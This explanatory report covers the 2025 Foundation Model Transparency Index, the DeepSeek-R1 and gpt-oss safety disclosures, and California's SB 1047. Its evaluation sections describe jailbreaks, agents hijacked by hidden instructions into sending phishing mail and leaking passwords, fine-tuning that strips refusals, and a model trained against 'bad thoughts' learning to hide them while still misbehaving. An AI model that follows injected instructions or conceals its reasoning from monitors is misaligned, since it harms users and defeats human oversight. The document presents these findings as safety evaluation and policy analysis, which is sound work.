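The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies on how much they tell the public about their foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run the index, and have published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The latest edition covers 13 models, including Google's Gemini 2.5. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, was also first author of the California Report.

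The index covers both training data and safety testing, so readers can use it to check whether developers who release their weights also disclose more about safety.

### How a company wins a point

The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored each company's flagship model on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and code; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release; and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as how people use the model and how the company handles incidents.

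Each indicator has a written standard and a sample answer. To earn the point for data size, for example, a company must give a figure in suitable units, such as three trillion tokens. For replicable data, the standard is the Open Source AI Definition's requirement to list the sources of public and purchasable data. Releasing the weights earns one point and can help a company earn others. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, earned a point for describing its model's architecture because it had published the configuration file.

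The team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public documents, using an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said it did not see itself as an AI developer. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies then saw their draft scores and could correct them or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

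For the 2023 edition, the researchers scored ten companies on publicly available information. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they used the same 100 indicators but asked 19 developers to submit reports. Fourteen did, and many of them released new information in the process. In 2025 the team rewrote most of the indicators, left nine unchanged, and made several stricter. A company could previously earn a point with a description as vague as "text generation", but must now list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

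### The 2025 scores

The average score was 41 out of 100. The last two columns of this table show Wan and colleagues' percentages for each topic, converted into points.

| Company | Flagship model's weights | Total (of 100) | Training data (of 17) | Risks and mitigations (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | 17 | 9 |
| Writer | Closed | 72 | 9 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | 11 | 6 |
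| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 3 | 7 |
| Google | Closed | 41 | 4 | 3 |
| Amazon | Closed | 39 | 2 | 5 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 3 | 2 |
| Meta | Open | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral | Closed | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney | Closed | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Closed | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Companies did worst on the size and contents of their training data, where they scored an average of 15 per cent of the available points. They also disclosed little about how people use their models (25 per cent), the computing power used in training (26 per cent) and the models' effects on society (29 per cent). Only IBM released code that lets others train its model. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team, IBM was also the only company to describe its training data well enough for outsiders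 to replicate the data.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's abilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk test results when they released the model. Google, whose first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was three weeks late, did not get the point for this. Wan and colleagues suggest the difference is commercial, because good results on abilities help to sell a model, while results on risks could help someone sue the company.

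Eight of the 13 companies described their mitigations, the measures a developer takes to reduce a risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed tests of how well their mitigations worked, and no company published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat such tests. No company reported how far its training data overlapped with the questions in its ability tests, so readers can't tell how much a model had memorised.

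The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Some of the fall comes from stricter indicators and some from the choice of companies. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22, while the nine companies also scored in 2024 averaged 49.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge these problems and address them by comparing the same companies, and in some cases the same indicators, across years. Seven of the nine returning companies scored lower than before. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95. In 2025, some companies no longer disclosed information they had given in 2024, such as the size of AI21 Labs' training data and the name of OpenAI's cloud provider. These examples are better evidence of a decline than the change in the average.

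### Do open-weight developers disclose more about safety?

The five developers with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight closed developers. Wan and colleagues report that the open group also led in each of the index's three main areas. But within the open group, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. The median open developer scored 32, below the closed median of 37.

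The open group's lead also depends on the topic. These are the average shares of the available points, with IBM's effect shown separately:

| Topic | Open-weight developers | Open-weight developers without IBM | Closed developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 52% | 40% | 18% |
| Size and contents of the data | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| Risks | 40% | 25% | 28% |
| Mitigations | 32% | 20% | 40% |
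| Release | 73% | 66% | 67% |
| Monitoring after release | 40% | 25% | 45% |

Open-weight developers disclosed much more about their data than the other developers did, even with IBM excluded. They disclosed more about risks only if IBM is included, and less about mitigations even then. The two groups scored about the same on the release indicators, which include change logs, terms of use and the risk level at which a company would hold a model back.

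Open-weight developers scored an average of 3.6 out of ten points on risks and mitigations combined, and closed developers averaged 3.4. Whether a company had released its weights was therefore almost no help in predicting how much it disclosed about safety.

The kind of customer a company serves predicted its score on risks and mitigations better. AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer, which sell their models mainly to other businesses, averaged six points out of ten, while the other nine companies averaged 2.3. Wan and colleagues think that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build it into their own products. All four companies also wrote their own reports, which tends to raise scores, but Google, Meta and OpenAI did the same and averaged only 3.7.

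Thirteen companies are too few to establish a general rule, and one very high score can greatly shift a group's average. The index also leaves out non-profits such as the Allen Institute for AI, which releases the training data for its Olmo models. Including non-profits would probably have widened the open group's lead on data. The index scores only one model per company, so Mistral counts as closed even though it has released the weights of other models.

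More recent evidence also suggests that open weights rarely come with full information about data. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source AI Definition asks for.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4

DeepSeek, which released the weights of its R1 model, scored 32, and Anthropic, which has not released those of Claude 4, scored 46. These scores are easy to compare because the index team compiled both reports from public documents and both companies responded to the drafts.

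DeepSeek disclosed much more than Anthropic about how it built its model, scoring 11 of the 34 points in that area to Anthropic's three. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), credits the company with disclosing the size of its training data (about 14.8 trillion tokens), the number and type of chips it used, and each stage of training. The scorers could calculate from these figures that training took about 67 days.

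Anthropic received its three points for explaining how it acquires data, how websites can block the program that collects their pages, and how it tells users that it may train on their conversations. For most of the other data indicators, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records Anthropic's answer that the information is "proprietary". On licensed data, Anthropic added that naming its sources "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". A safety advocate might well agree, but an open-source advocate would not, nor would a publisher wondering whether Anthropic had used its books.

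DeepSeek also left out some details about its data. It did not name the program that collects its web pages, and it did not answer when somebody asked on its public code site. It also did not say what share of the data came from each language or type of source. Nobody could rebuild either company's dataset from what it published.

The positions were reversed on safety, where Anthropic scored three of five points for risks, four of five for mitigations and four of seven for monitoring after release. It published the results of its risk tests when it released the model, named the outside parties it had hired to assess risks, matched its mitigations to particular risks and reported how well the mitigations worked.

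DeepSeek scored one point for risks, one for mitigations and none for monitoring. It got the risk point for listing the risks that the model might make things up and that people might misuse it in ways that affected privacy, copyright, data security, content safety or fairness. It did not get the point for publishing risk test results. Outsiders can download R1 and run the tests themselves, but the index gives DeepSeek one point for open weights and no more for the testing they make possible.

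### What a point is worth

A company earns a point for publishing a fact, whether or not the fact reflects well on it. It can earn the point on the pay and protection of its data workers by saying it doesn't know their conditions, and the point on free access for researchers by saying it offers none. This is reasonable in a measure of candour, but a high score doesn't mean that a company is careful.

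IBM, for example, scored 95. For the indicator on risk tests, it reported one Granite model's scores in seven categories, including violence, deception and leaks of personal information. None of the seven specifically covers biological weapons, hacking or evading human supervision, the dangers that most concern safety advocates. Leaving those out may be reasonable for a small model, since IBM put the cost of building one version at about $10 million. But a developer of a much more powerful model could earn the same point with the same tests.

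Attempts to grade the quality of companies' safety work have produced much lower marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares companies' published frameworks with risk-management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its rivals would have scored only 54 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concludes that even the strongest companies lack the safeguards and independent oversight that powerful AI systems need.

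Wan and colleagues see transparency as a means to other ends, such as reducing harm and promoting competition, and do not present their index as a measure of safety. They hope that scoring companies will encourage them to disclose more. Scoring can also encourage companies to tailor their answers to the scorers. Almost all of IBM's answers, for example, followed the format of the samples the team had provided. Stanford's centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, which the team says did not affect the results.

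Giving every indicator the same weight is also a choice, and it means that a chart of the staff who work on a model counts for as much as the results of its risk tests. Risks and mitigations together account for only ten of the 100 points, so a company could disclose nothing about either and still score 90. If only those ten points counted, OpenAI would rise from seventh place to joint second with Anthropic, and Writer would fall from second to sixth. An open-source advocate might prefer a ranking based on data and code, which would put OpenAI near the bottom. Wan and colleagues publish the scores for each topic, so readers can apply their own weights.

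Some companies object that disclosure can be dangerous. Google told the index team that details of its training data could help attackers corrupt the data, and that exact figures for computing power could expose trade secrets and make its models easier to reverse-engineer. Wan and colleagues discuss a similar worry about the indicator on preventing the theft of model weights, since describing a defence might help someone get round it. They reply that the indicator requires so little detail that any loss of security would be minimal. Eight companies scored the point, including Google and Anthropic, both of which had cited security when withholding other information.

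The index counts only public information, so a company gets no credit for test results it shares only with a government. This matters more as private reporting grows. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, warned in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly direct information "behind closed doors". Safety advocates may accept private reporting of details an attacker could use, but it doesn't help open-source developers, who need the material itself.

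## DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss: open weights with and without a safety report

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gave DeepSeek no credit for the risk tests that its open weights let other people run. Outsiders ran such tests on DeepSeek-R1 and learned a lot from them, but only after the weights were public. OpenAI took more care with gpt-oss, whose weights it released in August 2025. Before the release, it trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible, and it published the results along with the weights.

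### What DeepSeek released in January 2025

R1 is a reasoning model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's closed o1 model in mathematics. DeepSeek published the weights online under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, more than any other open-weight model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

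DeepSeek also published, and later expanded, a paper on its training method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of automated trial and error. In the stage that taught the model to reason, the model wrote 16 answers to each question and a program marked them. To compare each answer with the rest of its group, the training subtracted the group's average mark from the answer's mark and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers were right, each right answer would score about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the training would make answers like the right ones more likely. DeepSeek therefore needed few worked solutions written by people. The paper also gives settings such as the learning rate and the number of training steps, and other laboratories soon tried to repeat the method.

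DeepSeek did not release the training data. It also did not publish tests of whether R1 could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system, and it did not say what test result would have stopped it from releasing the weights.

### The safety report in the Nature version

On 17 September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek added details about its data and safety. DeepSeek described the base model's training data as web pages and e-books, and published samples of the prompts it had used in later training. It also disclosed that turning the base model into R1 had cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

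The most substantial addition was a safety report. DeepSeek took some of the report's figures from a public leaderboard in April 2025, so the report can't have informed the decision to release the weights in January.

Guo and colleagues tested both the weights alone and DeepSeek's own service, which adds a filter. The filter compares each user's message with a list of sensitive words. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, V3, which checks it against 11 safety rules that DeepSeek published in full. The service can then withdraw the answer.

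For its main test, the company wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English about discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics. It then added jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. These are the shares of answers that were unsafe:

| Model | Plain questions | Questions with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, weights alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
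| DeepSeek-R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, weights alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The figures for the American models include any filters their companies use. DeepSeek concluded that R1's own safety was "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. That conclusion is fair for plain questions, but with a jailbreak, R1's weights gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o did.

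DeepSeek also wrote that R1 handled questions about crime exceptionally well. This was true only on DeepSeek's own service, which has a filter, and where 6.6 per cent of the answers about crime were unsafe. Without the filter, 28.9 per cent were unsafe. People who download R1 don't get the filter, and DeepSeek advises developers to build a similar one.

The Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, acknowledges that further fine-tuning could compromise R1's safety protections. But DeepSeek did not test a fine-tuned copy, and the safety report still contained no tests of dangerous capabilities. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, posted on the publisher's community site, a critic called the safety evaluation "very thorough" but objected that fixed tests cannot anticipate what malicious users will try. The critic also complained that DeepSeek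 had not said where its data came from or whether the data raised copyright problems.

One of the referees was Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, the main platform for open models. He told Scientific American that outsiders would struggle to judge a model's risks unless developers routinely published much of this process, so he evidently did not think the weights were enough.

### What outsiders learned from R1's weights

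Academics had found R1's weaknesses well before DeepSeek reported them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (April 2025) found that R1 responded harmfully to a substantial share of unsafe prompts. The researchers also used R1 to write jailbreaks, which worked on R1 itself and on smaller models from Google and Meta. They saw some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, the DeepSeek model with the same base, and DeepSeek's own figures later also suggested this.

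The American government published a larger evaluation on 30 September 2025. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested R1, a May 2025 update called R1-0528, and a newer model, V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 public and private benchmarks. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the developers' online services. It could therefore test DeepSeek's models without the company's cooperation or its filter.

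NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek had reported 86 per cent for the original R1 without its filter, using different questions and jailbreaks. DeepSeek and NIST, which had no reason to favour the company, reached similar conclusions within two weeks of each other.

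CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

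Besides testing security, CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI also found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini, could match DeepSeek's best at 35 per cent lower cost.

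Eric Hartford, who develops open models, objected to almost all of this in *the demonization of deepseek*. Hartford accused CAISI of leaving out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, which would have shown that open models in general have fewer layers of protection. CAISI did include gpt-oss, but one open model is a weak basis for comparison. Hartford also pointed out that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias, and that nobody outside CAISI could reproduce results from private benchmarks.

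Developers can't train on the tests that CAISI keeps private, but readers have to trust CAISI's results on them, just as they have to trust a company that tests its own model. CAISI was also not neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results by saying "American AI dominates". The public weights are some protection against political bias, since anybody who doubts the jailbreak figures can download R1-0528 and test it.

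### What OpenAI published with gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The larger model has about 117 billion weights and fits on a single high-end chip, while the smaller one can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

OpenAI released no training data. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the data only as trillions of tokens of text focused on science, coding and general knowledge, with some hazardous material filtered out. OpenAI was also less specific than DeepSeek about its training method, saying that it used techniques similar to those behind its closed o3 model.

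The card gives much more detail about safety. It compares the models' refusals with those of OpenAI's closed o4-mini, and warns that gpt-oss is generally worse than o4-mini at following a developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. OpenAI called it a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems around gpt-oss and decide how to protect them.

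But anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals. OpenAI did this to a copy of gpt-oss by training it with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. The copy's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with a little adjustment it kept its abilities. A developer's refusal scores therefore apply to an open-weight model only until somebody changes it.

### How OpenAI tested for the worst case

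Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how much harm a determined attacker could do with gpt-oss. All five named authors worked at OpenAI. They imagined an attacker with expert knowledge, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not train such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further.

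The team played the role of this attacker, an exercise they called malicious fine-tuning. After removing the refusals, they trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They then checked whether either copy reached the level that OpenAI's safety framework calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives a novice meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

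The researchers compared the most dangerous version of gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If that version was no more capable than o3, it should be below High too. They also compared it with the open-weight models R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see how much the release would add to what attackers could already download.

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. The model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

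Extra training made little difference to hacking ability. All versions of gpt-oss scored below o3, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time or giving up too early. These results are reassuring only for now, because developers are working to remove those weaknesses from every new model.

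OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but did not significantly advance them. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models.

This kind of comparison depends on what other developers have released. When SecureBio made its assessment, R1-0528 was the strongest open model, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and by OpenAI's account they were competitive with gpt-oss, which made it look like less of an advance. If every developer compares its model only with those already released, open models could become very dangerous through a series of small steps,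 each of which looks harmless compared with the last. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk too.

The study also gives some reason to doubt how well data filtering works. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Thorough filtering had worked well in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, however. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filter may explain the difference, but say filters are hard to compare because developers often don't report in their model cards how much data they removed.

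### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. The reviewers received an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data and tests, and had one hour to question the researchers.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked very urgent. For example, it added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and wrote a new test of that skill with questions that were not online. It also tried some stronger ways of running the model as an agent, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability.

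OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting the other three urgent recommendations. The reviewers wanted every test run with a method that makes several attempts and keeps the best, but OpenAI expected little gain from this. They also wanted OpenAI to stop using one laboratory test as a criterion because it covered real problems imperfectly, and OpenAI replied that dropping the test would leave a major gap. Finally, they suggested measuring how far an open model could fill in for a closed one that refused to answer. OpenAI thought this would reveal little, since its closed models rarely refused the harmless-looking questions in most of its tests.

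The gpt-oss model card does not list the eight less urgent recommendations that OpenAI didn't act on. Still, few companies publish any record of the advice they rejected. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published four months earlier, did not name any outside testers.

Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly, because OpenAI kept the fine-tuned models to itself and only outlined how it trained them. It had good reason to, since the details would help a real attacker. But researchers with enough money could fine-tune gpt-oss themselves and see whether they get a more dangerous model than OpenAI did. They couldn't check the claims in a closed model's system card this way.

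### The two releases compared

| Item | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, MIT licence | Yes, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Training method | Detailed paper | Outline |
| Training data | General description; samples of prompts from September 2025 | General description |
| Reasoning visible to users | Yes | Yes |
| Tests of refusals and jailbreaks | Published eight months after release | Published on release |
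| Tests of dangerous capabilities | None | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research |
| Tests after malicious fine-tuning | None | Biology and hacking |
| Stated limit on risk | None | OpenAI's safety framework |
| Outside review of the safety work | Journal referees, after release | METR, SecureBio and Kang, before release |

An open-source advocate would probably prefer DeepSeek's release, because other developers learned from its paper how to build a reasoning model, although neither company provided what the Open Source AI Definition requires on data. A safety advocate would prefer OpenAI's release for a reason other than the weights, since both companies released those.

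### Testing before release or scrutiny afterwards

Safety advocates want worst-case tests before an open release because a developer can't recall the weights if later tests go badly. CAISI published its results on R1 eight months after the model became available. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the open-weight developer Z.AI, point out that a fix for an open-weight model helps only the users who choose to install it. They think developers should set stricter limits for open models because they can't rely on safeguards in their own services to catch misuse later.

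Closed models give some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. In July 2025, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that it treated as having High capability in biology. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are six to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Özcan and colleagues want developers to release a model openly only when credible evidence shows that they can control its risks. They warn that without a common standard, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

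Many open-source advocates trust scrutiny after release more than a company's own tests before it. A company that wants to launch a model has an interest in finding it safe, and its staff can only run the tests they think of. Once the weights are public, people with other interests and methods can examine them for years. Casper and colleagues say that R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Outsiders can also fix the problems they find. OpenAI notes that developers can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist the jailbreaks they encounter.

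R1's history gives this view some support. Academics exposed its weak safety training five months before DeepSeek published its own figures, and neither they nor CAISI needed DeepSeek's permission to test the model. But these studies mostly examined R1 as DeepSeek had released it. Few outsiders have both the expert data and the large amount of computing power that a worst-case test like OpenAI's requires.

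Late discovery matters less for faults such as censorship or bias, because users can switch to another model or retrain the one they have. But if outsiders discover that a fine-tuned copy can guide a novice through making a pathogen, people who might misuse it could already have the weights, and publishing the discovery might alert them to the capability. Pre-release testing is most valuable for dangers like this, and DeepSeek published nothing about them.

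### Visible reasoning

R1 and gpt-oss both let users read the model's full reasoning. Developers of closed models often hide it or show only a summary, partly to stop competitors from copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek used distillation to teach several smaller models to reason like R1, and released those as well.

According to press reports in January 2025, researchers at OpenAI thought that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by those models. It conceded that the base model had been trained on AI-written text from the web, and Guo and colleagues write that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

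Tunstall could not be certain that DeepSeek was right, but told Scientific American that other laboratories' attempts to repeat its method suggested the method worked well enough without copying. DeepSeek's openness about its method therefore made its denial of copying more credible. The training data would have been better evidence, but DeepSeek had not released it.

Safety researchers can use visible reasoning to catch cheating or deception only if that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on the reasoning of gpt-oss during training, because its earlier research had found that a model punished for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. Google later saw a similar effect in a small training run described in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

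DeepSeek directly trained R1's reasoning as well as its answers. Near the end of training, it rewarded the model for harmless responses and counted the reasoning as part of the response. It also rewarded R1 for reasoning in a single language, because earlier versions had mixed Chinese and English. R1's reasoning may therefore be a less reliable guide to its behaviour than that of gpt-oss, although DeepSeek's description of the training isn't enough to show how much less. Researchers know about these rewards only because DeepSeek published its training method in such detail.

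Unfiltered reasoning can also make a model's output less safe. On HarmBench, a public safety test, R1's weights scored 58 out of 100 when graders saw only the final answers, but 35 when they also saw the reasoning. Much of R1's poor performance came from reproducing copyrighted text such as song lyrics, so the gap doesn't mean that its reasoning was full of dangerous instructions. OpenAI still advises developers to filter or summarise gpt-oss's raw reasoning before showing it to users.

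### Evaluations of newer open-weight models

CAISI has continued to test Chinese open-weight models, and its results suggest that some of R1's faults were avoidable. In 2026 it assessed Z.AI's GLM-5.2. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it, and NIST judged the model "probably more robust" against such attacks than other open-weight models. GLM-5.2 shows that an open model can do much better than DeepSeek's did, though Hartford had blamed DeepSeek's poor results on the weaker protection of open models in general. Resistance to hijacking protects people who use the model in good faith, but it does not stop somebody from fine-tuning the model to do harm.

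CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a successor to one of the models that OpenAI had compared with gpt-oss. CAISI asked the model politically sensitive questions in several languages. NIST reports that it agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, but only 7 per cent in English. An evaluator who tested the model only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

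In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST called the most capable Chinese model it had tested. On a public software test, V4 Pro solved 74 per cent of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81 per cent. On a private test that CAISI built and kept out of developers' training data, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent. V4 Pro's lower score there doesn't necessarily mean it had memorised the public test, because OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini also did much worse on the private one. But the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 was much larger on the private test, which is a good argument for the secret benchmarks that Hartford disliked.

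The evaluation of V4 Pro covered hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It did not include a separate assessment of help with biological weapons, although biology was the area where OpenAI had found gpt-oss most capable. Outside evaluators choose what to test, so even a model with public weights and a detailed government evaluation may have no published assessment of the risk that most worries safety advocates.

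## SB 1047: why open-source groups opposed a safety bill

OpenAI chose to find out how dangerous a modified copy of gpt-oss could be. A year before OpenAI released gpt-oss, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to consider modified copies, and forbidden them to release a model if the risk was unreasonable. The bill's sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a group headed by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks. An early version passed the state Senate 32 to 1 in May 2024. Both houses had approved the final text by 29 August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

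### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. No public model was that large during the legislative debate. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

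Some of the duties were safety disclosure, which a developer can do whether or not it releases the weights. Before training began, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol, much like a safety framework, explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut it down. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report. It could black out trade secrets and anything that might endanger the public, but the state's attorney general could ask for the full text of both documents. The developer had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. It also had to keep, but not publish, test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.

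The bill's other main duties concerned control of the model. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering and make sure it could be shut down promptly. Before releasing the model, or using it for most purposes other than training and testing, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if there was still an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative (a copy or modified version) would cause or materially enable such a harm.

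If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to the public, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also sue for damages.

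The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, though planning would begin only after the legislature provided the money. A new Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's detailed rules, and one of its nine seats would be reserved for the open-source community.

### How a duty of control can work as a ban

A company that offers a model only through its own service can watch for misuse, close an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can't do any of this to the copies on other people's machines. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, which addresses an early version of the bill, says that after somebody downloads an open model, "by design developers no longer have control". The Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities and developers. Meta and IBM back it,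 according to Transformer's *Wiener*, a report on a public meeting with the senator.

The bill made the original developer responsible for modified copies of a model, which the developer could not control after releasing the weights. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published in July 2024, argues that if Meta had to vouch for copies of Llama that someone else had retrained to stop refusing requests, it might be able to comply only by keeping the weights private. Meta's newest model at the time had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold, but its successor could easily exceed that threshold.

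A rule could apply equally to open and closed models and still make open release impossible, because an open-weight developer has to do all its safety work before release and predict what strangers will do with the model for as long as copies exist. Developers could not have solved this problem through licence terms, because the bill would have voided any contract that shifted their liability to users in return for access.

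A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but called the bill "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, also expected developers to stop releasing open models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She pointed out that many small companies have access to advanced models only because bigger companies make them available.

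### What the shutdown amendment fixed

The shutdown requirement especially alarmed critics. An early version of the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, including all copies and derivatives, on every computer controlled by the developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. One exception seemed meant for openly licensed models, but the California Chamber of Commerce complained that it was "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

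In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) amended the definition to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control. Its staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", because the models people downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". But Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in open-source AI, pointed out in August that the duty still covered original models "whether in the control of the developer or not". The final bill closed this gap by requiring developers to be able to stop only their training runs and the models and derivatives they controlled. It counted even unmodified copies as derivatives, so developers did not have to be able to switch off copies that other people had downloaded.

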